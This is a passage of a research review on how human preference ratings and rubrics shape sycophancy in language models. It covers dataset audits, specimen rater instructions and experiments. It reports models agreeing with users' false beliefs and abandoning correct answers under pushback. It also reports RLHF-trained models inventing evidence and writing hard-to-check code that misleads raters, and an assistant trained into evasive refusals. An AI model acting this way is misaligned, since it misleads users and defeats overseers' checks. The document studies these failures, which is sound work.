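In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at the company Skywork AI had language models label each pair of responses by task type, how objective the choice was and how controversial it was, and draft a short guideline for that pair. Raters then checked the labels and judged the pair under rules that varied with them. For factual questions, the rules required a web search.

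They also measured how much each part helped. Before the new judgments, their reward model averaged 71.0 on a set of benchmarks. Data from raters who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised this to 71.4. Adding the labels and guidelines raised it to 72.1, and adding search and AI tools as well raised it to 74.2. The step from 71.4 to 72.1 comes closest to isolating the effect of written guidance, but it is hard to trust because each version used a different subset of the data, and reward models trained on those subsets beforehand already differed by up to 0.6 points. The benchmarks also measure general quality, not sycophancy.

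### One overall vote or separate scores

A single vote doesn't record how much weight each rater gave to accuracy. If raters score helpfulness and correctness separately, the developer can choose that weight openly and change it later. Suppose a rater scores the answer that accepts the Great Wall myth 4 for helpfulness and 1 for correctness, and scores the correction 3 and 4. If the developer gives correctness a weight of w and helpfulness a weight of 1 − w, the totals are 4 − 3w for the myth and 3 + w for the correction. The correction wins whenever w is above 1/4.

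Raters also seem to agree more when the questions are narrow. Glaese and colleagues collected 1,078 conversations in which people tried to make the chatbot break either one specific rule or a general rule against harmful statements. Two raters independently judged each conversation against every rule. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, their agreement was 0.53 on whether the chatbot had broken any specific harm rule and 0.37 on whether it had broken the general one.

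The specific questions were better for training too. The researchers trained two classifiers on the same judgments, one that read the rule along with the conversation and one that read only the conversation. Given one conversation that broke a rule and one that did not, the classifier that read the rule ranked them correctly 85 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the other classifier.

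The general rule was still useful, because at least 19 of the 566 conversations aimed at it turned up harms that no specific rule covered. That is a good reason to keep one open question on the form. These rules dealt with matters such as threats and stereotypes, where raters may find it easier to agree than on whether an answer flatters, and raters who agree can still be wrong.

### Correctness before preference

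If raters give separate scores, someone has to decide which one they give first. InstructGPT's raters scored each output from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it before they ranked the outputs. A published screenshot shows eight of these questions, including one on whether the output gives harmful advice but none on whether it is false, though OpenAI changed the questions during the project. When Glaese and colleagues checked Sparrow's facts themselves, they judged each answer before judging the evidence displayed beside it.

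*TruthfulQA* (2021), a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, uses a rating form devoted to truth. Judges do not know which model wrote an answer. They give it one of 13 labels, such as "mostly true" or "contradiction", and consult a reliable source where appropriate. A table fixed in advance converts each label to a score, so judges don't have to choose between a 0.7 and a 0.8.

Rating correctness first may help because a rater who has just marked an answer "false" must contradict that rating to prefer it. In the opposite order, a rater who already likes an answer may look less hard for its mistakes. This reasoning is plausible, but none of these projects compared the two orders. A simple test would be to assign the order at random and compare choices on mixed pairs. In either order, a rater who shares the user's mistake will mark as "true" an answer that repeats it.

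### When the rater cannot tell

When raters must choose between two answers, those who can't assess the claim still vote, and their votes can change the result. Suppose 100 raters compare an answer that corrects a user's claim with one that agrees with it. Sixty know enough to assess the claim, and 39 of them choose the correction while 21 choose the agreeing answer. The other 40 go by tone, and 32 of them choose the agreeing answer, which wins by 53 votes to 47. If those 40 could answer "cannot tell" and did, the agreeing answer would get 21 of the remaining 60 votes, or 35 percent.

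Projects have handled this in different ways. Bai and colleagues recorded no ties and left out comparisons where the rater marked the weakest possible preference, which removes some guesses but not confident ones. OpenAI encouraged raters to mark ties between outputs of similar quality. Sparrow's raters could answer "unsure", and Liu, Zeng and colleagues discarded pairs that a rater could not decide. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, raters can mark "Neither response is valid", and a pair is removed if even one rater does so.

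A rating form loses information if it uses one option for pairs whose answers are equally good, pairs in which both answers accept the user's mistake, and pairs the rater lacks the knowledge to judge. Dropping a pair in which both answers accept the mistake loses little, because neither answer offers a correction to prefer. A pair the rater can't judge should go to someone who can check it, because users may be misled on just such questions. If a company throws away all the pairs its raters can't judge, its data will lean towards easy questions.

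Raters paid a flat fee can use "cannot tell" to skip work, and raters who firmly believe a misconception will not use it.

### Written reasons

Asking raters for a reason may make them think harder, and it leaves a record that others can inspect. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) told raters to focus on the substance of the answers, then used a language model to sort their written reasons by 24 factors from earlier research on sycophancy. Factors related to sycophancy, such as matching what the user had said, appeared in 1.4 percent of the reasons. Style appeared in 5.9 percent, and qualities close to the dataset's own criteria appeared in 90.1 percent.

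*HelpSteer2-Preference* credits the guidance for these low figures. That may be right, but the paper compares its figures with those from earlier studies, not with figures from raters who worked without the guidance. The reasons raters give may also differ from the real causes of their choices. A rater who has read that substance matters knows what kind of reason to write, and few people would write "I chose this one because it agreed with the user", even if it were true.

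In Community Alignment, raters' explanations served mainly as a check on effort. Raters explained 44 percent of their comparisons, and auditors graded samples of these explanations as high, medium or low quality. A group of raters could leave the training phase only when at least 85 percent of its sampled explanations were medium or better. Zhang, Milli and colleagues removed more than 350 people who failed several quality or performance checks. This kind of audit can catch pasted or AI-written text, but a fluent and detailed defence of a myth could pass it.

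Raters' written reasons are most useful if someone reads them before combining the votes. *HelpSteer3-Preference* keeps the three judgments on each pair that agree most with one another and records their rounded average. Suppose five raters compare an answer that corrects the user with one that agrees, on a scale from −3 (the correction is much better) to 3 (the agreeing answer is much better). If they give 2, 2, 1, −3 and −3, the filter keeps the first three and records a 2, although the average of all five is −0.2. If the two dissenters were the only raters who looked up the fact, the filter has deleted the only informed judgments, and someone who read their reasons first might have noticed.

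### Credit for correction and for doubt

In an example from the InstructGPT guidelines, a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail. The output should refute the premise, not reply that "It's not totally clear". Raters should therefore reward an answer that corrects a false belief, and not one that treats a settled matter as uncertain. A vague hedge can be sycophantic because it lets the user keep the mistaken belief.

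Rewarding doubt without limits can make an assistant evasive. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, points out that an assistant that answered everything with "I don't know" would be harmless but completely useless. It reports that crowdworkers in the earlier project had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. The assistant trained on their choices often refused to answer controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. *TruthfulQA* accounts for empty answers by scoring how informative an answer is separately from whether it is true.

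Under a good instruction, raters would therefore reward expressions of uncertainty only where the evidence is uncertain. None of these projects measured how such an instruction affects sycophancy, or the effect of explicitly rewarding correction when people are the judges. The closest evidence comes from an experiment with an AI judge.

### What rubrics taught a small model

Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched about 3,600 values, drawn from a catalogue of real conversations with AI assistants, for those most likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. They chose 20, including empathy, courtesy, mentorship and social harmony. Each value had two rubrics, one for judging with that value first and one for judging with its opposite first. Several rubrics, including the one for supportiveness, came close to requiring sycophancy. The one for social harmony rewards answers that "avoid contentious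 corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

The researchers then trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, under each of the 40 rubrics and under a neutral one. The model wrote eight answers to each training prompt, the AI judge scored them from 1 to 5 under the rubric, and GRPO made the better-scoring answers more likely. After 1,000 training steps, every version answered the same roughly 3,300 messages, written to invite sycophantic agreement.

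| Rubric | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Puts the value first | 39.88% |
| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Puts the opposite first | 36.93% |

The gap between the paired rubrics averaged 2.95 percentage points and was in the same direction for all 20 values. It was largest for supportiveness, at almost 6 points. It also grew throughout training, from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 1.66 after 500, so a longer run might have widened it further.

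The researchers chose these values because they expected them to have an effect. When they repeated the experiment with 20 values picked at random, stressing some values, such as "self-expression", raised inappropriate agreement, while stressing others, such as "realistic expectations", lowered it. The result shows that a pleasant-sounding rubric can make a model more sycophantic, but not how often rubrics do so in practice. The experiment also used only one small model and an AI judge. A human rater might read "be supportive" with more common sense, or might ignore it.

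Compared with the neutral rubric, supportive rubrics added about 2 points and the opposite kind removed only about 1, even though many of the opposite kind explicitly told the judge to reward correction. Part of that small improvement may reflect a tendency to disagree whether or not a claim is valid, because none of the test messages contained a claim labelled as valid.

### Whose views go into the rubric?

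Detailed rubrics can impose the designer's opinions on everyone who uses the model. One of the randomly chosen rubrics, on environmental consciousness, has the judge favour answers that affirm the user's environmentally minded framing "even when scientific evidence is mixed or contested". A company that trained on it would take a side in scientific disputes and flatter some of its users. Community Alignment avoided an outside rubric, which suits a project that wants to learn how people's values differ, because raters who all apply one company's criteria can't reveal those differences.

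But vague criteria also let opinions in. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) audited the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF, which Anthropic collected without clear guidelines on what counted as harmless. Most workers took harm to mean something racist, violent or illegal, but some wrote prompts that could hardly lead to harm, such as asking whether time flows only forward. This part of the audit examined only the prompts, so it shows how workers understood the task, not how they rated answers. At one point in the HH-RLHF project, roughly 20 people had produced about 80 percent of the data. Their own definitions shaped the result as much as any rubric would have, and outsiders had no document to criticise.

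It is better to be strict about facts and leave matters of taste open. Liu, Zeng and colleagues do roughly this by varying the rules according to objectivity and controversy. The difficulty is then sorting the pairs correctly. When people checked 500 of the AI-written labels, they accepted the objectivity label 87.4 percent of the time, so about one pair in eight could have gone to raters under the wrong kind of rule.

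### Specimen instructions for a false belief

A user writes, "I've had the flu for three days and feel awful. Antibiotics kill viruses, so which one should I ask my doctor for?" Both answers express sympathy. Answer A then names an antibiotic, while Answer B explains that antibiotics do not work on viruses and suggests asking the doctor about antiviral drugs. The instructions below would suit this pair. They do not reveal that the user is wrong, so a company could also use them for other factual prompts.

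| Instruction to the rater | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Before you read the answers, list what the user states as fact. Mark each claim true, false, disputed or "cannot tell". Feelings are not claims. | An AI grader that assesses the claim first matched the human majority on 275 of 299 items, according to Bhattacharjee and colleagues. Untested with raters. |
| 2. Look up any claim you are not certain about, and save the source. | Liu, Zeng and colleagues got their largest gain from a protocol that required this for factual questions. They measured general quality, not sycophancy. |
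| 3. Take each answer on its own. Does it state or accept anything false? Answer yes, no or "cannot tell". | Glaese and colleagues found that raters agreed more on specific questions than on a general one about harm. Untested for flattery. |
| 4. Give credit for correcting a false claim, even if the user may not enjoy it. Give none for contradicting a true one. | The first sentence follows the guidelines of Ouyang and colleagues. With an AI judge, rubrics that favoured correction lowered inappropriate agreement by about 1 point. The second sentence is untested. |
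| 5. Give credit for stated doubt only where the evidence is in doubt. | The same guidelines reject a hedge about a settled fact. Effect untested. |
| 6. Sympathy is welcome, but it does not make up for a false answer. | Rubrics that stressed support without this limit made a small model more sycophantic. The line itself is untested. |
| 7. Now choose the better answer. Choose "neither" if both accept a false claim, and "cannot tell" if you could not settle the facts. | *HelpSteer3-Preference* and Sparrow offered similar options. Effect on sycophancy untested. |
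| 8. In a sentence or two, name the passage that decided your choice. | Helps later audits, as in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Untested as a way to change choices. |

A rater who follows these steps marks the claim about antibiotics as false, answers "yes" to line 3 for answer A and "no" for answer B, and chooses B. Line 6 makes no difference here because both answers are sympathetic, but it would matter if B were curt.

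As with gold items, raters should also get the same form with prompts in which the user is right, such as one from a user who knows that antibiotics do not kill viruses. To find out whether a line works, a company could remove it for a random half of the raters and compare the two groups' choices on mixed pairs.

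## Audits of existing preference data and of the models trained on it

A company can write careful instructions and still collect ratings that favour agreement with the user. Several large sets of ratings are public, so researchers can check which answers raters chose without collecting new ratings. To audit a set, they label both answers in each comparison for some property, such as agreement, and count how often raters chose the answer with more of it.

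### What Anthropic's raters rewarded

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's stated beliefs. A feature counted as +1 if answer A had more of it, −1 if answer B did, and 0 if the two were alike. They then used the features to predict the raters' choices:

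P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the difference in scores split into named parts. Each φ is a feature's label and each α is its weight. The researchers estimated the weights with Bayesian regression, which starts with an assumption and revises it using the data. They first assumed that every weight was close to zero and as likely to be negative as positive, so a feature received a large weight only if the raters' choices supported one.

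A regression on the labels correctly predicted 71.3 percent of held-out choices. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same dataset reached about 72 percent. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, even when the researchers dropped a sixth of the data or left out another feature. In some of these checks, an authoritative tone predicted choices better. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, so an answer that matched the user's beliefs would win at most about 56 percent of the time against an otherwise identical one. Truthful answers also won more often.

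The weak point is the label for matching beliefs. The researchers asked GPT-4 which answer "agrees better with the preferences, biases, and beliefs" of the user. This also covers answers that aren't sycophantic, such as giving vegetarian recipes to a user who asked for them or agreeing with a user who says that the Earth orbits the Sun. The regression controls for the truthfulness label, which helps, but it cannot separate raters who reward flattery from raters who reward an assistant for following instructions.

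### Convincing falsehoods against corrections

For a more direct test, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions from a podcast about health fads, the TruthfulQA benchmark and suggestions by GPT-4. In each prompt, a user states one misconception and asks for a comment. The researchers instructed a model to defend the misconception as persuasively as it could, drew 4,096 responses and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. They compared this response with a one-line dismissal, such as "I don't think that's right", and with a full paragraph explaining the mistake.

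The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the falsehood above the one-line correction for 95 percent of the misconceptions. That figure probably reflects style as much as truth, since the falsehood came with a developed argument and the correction gave no reasons. The full explanation usually scored higher than the falsehood, but for the hardest of eight groups of misconceptions, the falsehood still scored higher 45 percent of the time.

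The 45 percent figure also calls for some caution. The researchers called a misconception hard if Claude 2 rated it likely to be true, so the hardest group tends to include claims that are nearly true or in dispute, such as "vegan diets can prevent chronic disease". The researchers warn that some of their misconceptions may be true, and they recommend a larger and better-checked set.

Five crowdworkers per misconception then chose between the falsehood and the full explanation. They tended to choose the explanation, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers had not written the prompts, and the researchers told them not to check facts elsewhere. Independent rating therefore did not stop persuasive falsehoods from winning some comparisons when raters relied only on their own knowledge. An ordinary assistant rarely produces the best of 4,096 attempts at deception, so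 the test indicates how raters might cope with a very capable sycophant but provides little evidence of how often they meet one.

### Three datasets under one grader

Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2026 with a method that checks whether the user is right. They sampled up to 50,000 examples each from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, and kept those in which the user makes a claim, 41,783 in total.

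Their AI grader first gives the claim one of the seven validity labels and notes how open the user seems to disagreement and how much harm a wrong reply could do. It then scores the reply's agreeability from 0 (a strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation), regardless of whether the user is right. It also gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether the reply agreed inappropriately, based on the type of reply and the validity of the claim.

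The grader's verdict matches human judgment fairly well. Three of the researchers labelled 299 replies, and the grader disagreed with their majority on 24. In all 24 cases it flagged inappropriate agreement where the majority did not, so it flags too much. Five experienced annotators labelled and then discussed 99 other examples, and the grader matched their agreed verdict on 92. Judgments about which of two replies is more agreeable are much less certain. When the researchers used three different AI models as graders, any two of them gave the same answer for only 54 to 61 percent of pairs. A grader that treats a popular myth as true will also count agreement with it as appropriate.

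The table shows how often the chosen answer was more agreeable than the rejected one. In Community Alignment, raters picked one answer out of four, so the researchers compared the chosen answer with each of the other three.

| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equal | Chosen answer less agreeable | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
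| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Ties distort these gaps. When ties are excluded, the more agreeable answer won about 59 percent of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and between 52 and 53 percent in Community Alignment. Raters in the first two datasets therefore favoured agreement about equally, and HH-RLHF has the larger gap only because its answers differed more often. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the grader, Chatbot Arena has the larger gap, at 10.2 points compared with 7.1 for HH-RLHF. Community Alignment has the smallest gap under all three graders.

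### When the user is wrong

The totals combine users who were right with users who were wrong, so it is more useful to split the examples by the validity and subject of the claim. The table lists some of these groups, with gaps in points.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
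| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Sharma and colleagues found earlier that HH-RLHF rewards answers that match the user's beliefs, but much of the agreement it rewards is warranted. The gap in favor of agreement is 14.5 points when the user states a valid fact and only 3.4 when the user makes an invalid moral claim.

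Chatbot Arena looks worse. Its largest gap in the table, 23.4 points, is for invalid moral or interpersonal claims, where a good answer would usually object. In one of the grader's reference examples for moral questions, a tenant wants to punish a negligent landlord with reviews from several accounts, and the sycophantic reply goes along with the idea. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because Bhattacharjee and colleagues give no margins of error for these groups and state only that each has more than 100 comparisons. In a group of about 100, with 60 percent of the comparisons not tied, chance alone could shift the gap by about 15 points in either direction. The −2.3 for Community Alignment may not differ from zero.

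The user's manner also matters. On contested claims in Chatbot Arena, voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 18.8 points when the user seemed closed to disagreement and by 6.0 points when the signals were mixed. When users made an invalid claim but invited criticism, voters favoured the less agreeable answer by 3.5 points. Chatbot Arena users vote on the answers to their own prompts, so people who sounded as if they wanted support may have voted for it.

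Mixed pairs, in which one answer accepts the user's mistake and the other corrects it, are especially relevant to training. Their rough equivalent in the audit is pairs in which the grader flagged exactly one answer for inappropriate agreement. In HH-RLHF, the flagged answer won in 8.8 percent of all comparisons and lost in 6.4 percent, so it won about 58 percent of these pairs. The same calculation gives about 55 percent for Chatbot Arena and 50 percent for Community Alignment.

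Bhattacharjee and colleagues report these results as gaps of 2.3, 2.0 and 0.1 points across all comparisons, and call the preference slight. It is slight as a share of the whole dataset, but a small gap is poor evidence that training on the data is safe. In the simplified example from the theory of RLHF, a 55 percent share of mixed pairs was enough to raise an assistant's agreement with a false belief from 30 to 54 percent. The example is not a forecast, and the audit's pairs are only as reliable as its grader.

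Chatbot Arena voters also disliked the opposite mistake, wrongly contradicting the user. When exactly one of the two answers did this, it lost about 74 percent of the time. The voters were right to reject it, but a reward model that cannot tell a wrongful contradiction from a needed correction could learn from those votes to score both lower.

Cheng and colleagues, as summarised by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, use "social sycophancy" to mean excessive validation of a person's desired self-image. They compared preferred and rejected answers in four datasets and found significantly more social sycophancy in the preferred ones, though the differences were small. This separate team, using a different definition of sycophancy, thus also found that raters modestly favoured it.

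### Who wrote the prompts, and what else differed

Community Alignment has a small gap, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that its representative raters and more varied answers may help to capture preferences against undue validation. Their comparison cannot establish this, because the three datasets differ in nearly every way.

If, as conjectured, people are more inclined to reward agreement with prompts they wrote themselves, the first thing to check is whether the raters wrote the prompts. Chatbot Arena's voters judge replies to their own prompts. HH-RLHF's workers did too, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They asked the model for help with tasks of their own choosing and picked between two replies at each step. The audit describes them as choosing answers "as if they had written the requests", which could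 suggest that someone else wrote them. The workers may still have cared less about a request made for pay than a person with a real problem would.

Community Alignment is also partly author-coupled. Zhang and colleagues supplied some of the opening prompts, and raters wrote the rest. Raters also wrote every later message in each two-to-four-turn conversation, so they judged replies to their own words in at least half of the comparisons. Author-coupling alone therefore cannot explain why the gap is so much smaller in this dataset.

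The dataset would allow a better test of the effect of authorship, since the same pool of raters judged both supplied prompts and their own. Bhattacharjee and colleagues split the data by language and country, but not by who wrote the prompt. Splitting by who wrote the prompt would still be imperfect, because people choose different subjects when they write for themselves.

The datasets differ in their answers as much as in their prompts. In Chatbot Arena, the two answers usually come from different models, so one may be both more agreeable and better written. For the opening turn in Community Alignment, the researchers told a single model to write three answers together that represented diverse values, and they added a default answer from Meta's Llama. Four answers that differ in their values may hardly differ in how far they agree with the user, which could account for the 70 percent tie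 rate.

The datasets also differ in subject matter. About 92 percent of the HH-RLHF examples involve factual claims, compared with 59 percent in Community Alignment, where claims about the user's own character or abilities are far more common. Language seems less important, since the gap was 0.7 points when Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked only at English conversations in Community Alignment.

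The protocol did not make every group of raters resistant to flattery either. Among Community Alignment's American raters, the gap was +10.1 points for invalid factual claims and −14.2 points for contested claims that users made about themselves. These figures are rough because they rest on 375 and 267 comparisons, but they hardly suggest that these raters consistently prefer correction, and an average near zero can hide opposite preferences on different kinds of claims.

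### Letting the data supply the features

An auditor who looks only for agreement with the user will miss other habits that do similar damage. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that starts without a list of features and applies it to seven preference datasets.

The method works in three steps:

- Software turns each answer into a long series of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one answer's series from the other's. A small neural network, called a sparse autoencoder, then learns to rebuild the difference from a few building blocks. It has 32 of these features for each dataset and uses four per pair on average.
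- A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what sets the answers apart. Another model tests the description on new pairs, and the researchers discard descriptions that fail.
- A regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant.

The features achieved about 67 percent of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. They also correspond to reasons people give. In Community Alignment, 60 percent of raters' written explanations matched at least one feature present in the pair, compared with 33 percent for randomly picked absent features.

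Some of the results bear on truthfulness. In HH-RLHF, answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question won 14 points less often. A model trained on these choices may learn to sound certain when it should not, although some of those answers were surely evasive. In Community Alignment, optimistic answers that left out criticism won 12 points more often.

That last result seems to conflict with the near-zero agreement gap in the same dataset, but both can be right because the studies measured different things. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked only at conversations in which the user made a claim, and measured how far the answer endorsed it. Raters may not care much whether an answer endorses their claim but still prefer one that spares them bad news. Someone seeking advice on a weak business plan could be misled by an answer that endorses the plan or by one that leaves out its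 problems.

Descriptions of features can mislead too. Community Alignment's raters showed a 34-point preference against answers that stressed environmental sustainability, although 75 percent of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was irrelevant to most of the prompts. Relying on the regression alone would have led to the wrong conclusion about the raters' politics.

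A more basic limit for studying sycophancy is that the method can detect a preference for confidence or optimism but not for falsehood. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, partly because the numerical representation of an answer is unlikely to capture whether it is correct.

### Repairing the votes

Movva and colleagues also used their audit to repair the data. Chatbot Arena's voters disliked refusals, which won 31 percentage points less often. In the pairs where refusal was the strongest feature, one answer typically refused a toxic request while the other complied, and voters usually chose the one that complied. The researchers reversed the recorded choice in up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained a small reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9 to 46.2 percent, where guessing would score 25 percent.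 Its scores on other abilities, such as mathematics and following instructions, did not change significantly.

The same correction changed the site's ranking of models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points on the rating scale, which works like chess ratings, and 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points.

A developer could try something similar for sycophancy. In the HH-RLHF sample that Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded, roughly 1,600 comparisons had only the chosen answer flagged for inappropriate agreement. People with access to sources could check that many by hand, and would need to because the grader flags too many answers. Nobody in these studies has trained a model on ratings repaired this way. Reversing a vote also replaces the rater's judgment with the developer's, which is easier to defend for a false claim about vaccines than for a dispute between neighbours.

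### How much can ratings explain?

Sharma and colleagues had reason to doubt that raters are the only source of sycophancy, because Claude 2 was sycophantic before reinforcement learning began. Training against the reward model then made the assistant more likely to tailor its feedback to the user's tastes and to repeat the user's mistakes. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, the chosen answers repeated the user's mistakes less often.

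In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 saved versions of open models from five families to find where sycophancy originates. Some were base models, which have only learned to predict text. Others had gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and some of these had also gone through preference training. Each model answered multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence claiming that a particular option was correct.

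Counting how often a model changes its answer can be misleading, because the count depends on how strongly the model favored that answer at the start. Suppose a model gives the right option seven times the probability of a wrong one, and a user's claim cuts that ratio to a quarter of its value. The right option still leads, by 7 to 4, so the model keeps its answer. If the ratio had started at three, the same reduction would have made the model switch. Yao and colleagues therefore measured the starting lead and the effect of the claim separately.

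Every base model already moved towards whichever option a claim named. Base models also ranked sources much as their later versions did, for example giving a professor more weight than a stranger who is usually wrong. Across ten such comparisons, repeated over models and datasets, the order agreed in 196 of 200 cases. Part of the effect is mere suggestion, since a sentence that mentioned an option without endorsing it had between half and all of the effect of the professor's statement. Later training made the models hold their answers much more firmly, so they changed them less often even where a claim carried as much weight as before.

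Objections in conversation had a different effect. After a model answered correctly, the researchers replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three base models that could take this test mostly kept their answers. Every later version changed its answer more often than its base model, however firmly it had first answered. Even on the questions they had answered most firmly, the released models abandoned 6 to 52 percent of their correct answers. Proposing a particular wrong answer was even more effective, and later versions adopted it on 61 to 100 percent of questions.

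This points to post-training, the stages after the base model, but not specifically to ratings. In the Tülu 3 family, giving way was most common right after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training then reduced it. In the OLMo 2 family, it rose at every stage. Raters' tastes might still have influenced supervised fine-tuning if an assistant trained on ratings wrote some of the example answers. Yao and colleagues did not vary the training data, so they cannot say what in the training was responsible.

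### Studies that disagree

Yao and colleagues describe conflicting findings on whether base models are sycophantic and whether further training makes them more so. In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that large base models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. In 2023, Wei and colleagues also found the tendency in large base models, but found that training to follow instructions increased it. A writer known as nostalgebraist ran one of the Perez tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy.

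More recent work has not settled whether sycophancy starts in the base model or in later training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found an internal pattern linked to sycophancy very early in the training of a base model, and the finished assistant inherited it. Gupta and colleagues concluded that base models barely give way and that later training makes them susceptible.

Yao and colleagues argue that much of the conflict disappears once researchers distinguish deferring to a claim in the prompt from backing down in conversation. That distinction explains only some of the disagreement. Perez and nostalgebraist used the same kind of test and got different results from different base models. Genadi and colleagues found that small base models abandoned their answers about half the time under a bare challenge, whereas the base models in the 13-version study mostly held on. Blank and colleagues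 found that giving way grows mainly during preference training; in Tülu 3, it fell during that stage. Part of the difference may arise because base models have not learned to hold a conversation and researchers get them to do so in different ways.

The main tests in the 13-version study were also narrow. They used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, read a single letter as the answer and allowed one objection. Models that reason at length before they answer might behave differently.

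Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 finished assistants, none from the newest generation, with essentially the same messages as in their rubric experiment. Rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from about 0.2 percent for Claude 4.6 Opus to about 48 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The exact ranking deserves some caution because a Claude model wrote the messages and a Gemini model graded the replies, but such a wide range suggests that developers can avoid most of this behaviour.

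Part of the problem arises after training. When the researchers placed a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by 7 points on average, and by 21 for GPT-4o Mini. Better ratings might make a model less sensitive to such profiles, and a developer can also leave the profile out when a user needs a factual correction.

### What old votes can settle

Audits are good at finding which comparisons to examine. With some computing, a developer can sort tens of thousands of old comparisons, pick out those in which raters preferred a flattering answer to a correction, and have someone read them. But an audit can detect only the differences that the answers contain. If few pairs in a dataset include one flattering answer and one that isn't, the preferred and rejected answers would differ little in flattery overall, even if the raters strongly favored it.

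An audit also cannot show why raters preferred an answer. Chatbot Arena's voters may have favoured agreement with invalid moral claims because they shared those views or enjoyed the support. The answers that objected may also have been preachy or come from weaker models. Each explanation calls for a different remedy. Independent raters would help if voters were rewarding support for themselves, but not if the corrections were badly written.

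Only an experiment that assigns raters at random, as in the proposed test of authorship, can show whether a collection protocol changes the ratings.

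## Experiments on raters: time, sources and AI help

Old ratings cannot show what raters would have chosen with more time, a source to read or a second opinion. To find out, researchers count the mistakes raters make on answers already known to be right or wrong. False positives, where a rater approves a wrong answer, matter most because they reward a model for being persuasive.

### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

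In 2024, Wen and colleagues compared what raters approved with what was correct, before and after RLHF, on two tasks. In the first, from the reading benchmark QuALITY, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Several people working without a time limit had already determined the right answer. In the second, from the programming benchmark APPS, the model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed every official test, 34 per problem on average.

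For the reading task, the researchers hired 35 people through the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes per answer and could read the passage as they worked. For the programming task, 10 engineering and computer science students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Raters didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

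The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters. One reading model trained against a reward model that had learned from people's judgments on this task, and another trained against a reward model that had learned from Chatbot Arena votes. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest official tests, because a pilot study had found that raters mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

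| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers that raters approved | All judgments in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments on the task | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. In the first, raters were wrong more often than they would have been by guessing at random. The figures for wrong answers cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the two versions are compared on the same questions.

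After training, the reading models argued more consistently for wrong answers, and raters found their invented evidence more convincing. The programming model wrote code that was hard to read, so raters relied on their own three to five tests, and some wrong programs passed them all. One such program passed only 27 percent of the official tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58 percent, but its mistake was easy to see.

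Raters made an effort. They used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model than on those from the untrained one. When the researchers trained a model on true correctness instead, its wrong answers misled people far less, which suggests that the flawed rewards were the cause. The study covers only two tasks, and its models are old and small by today's standards, but the mechanism doesn't depend on a model being weak.

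### Would more time have helped?

Wen and colleagues varied the model but kept the time limits fixed, so their study does not measure the benefit of more time. The time limit for reading was tight. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which would take about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute.

Other evidence on time is indirect. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how raters read the answers they were comparing and found that they covered only about 58 percent of the words. Pairs of raters who disagreed had read slightly more slowly than pairs who agreed (338 milliseconds per word versus 315). Difficult comparisons probably cause both slow reading and disagreement, so this does not mean that slow reading makes judgments worse.

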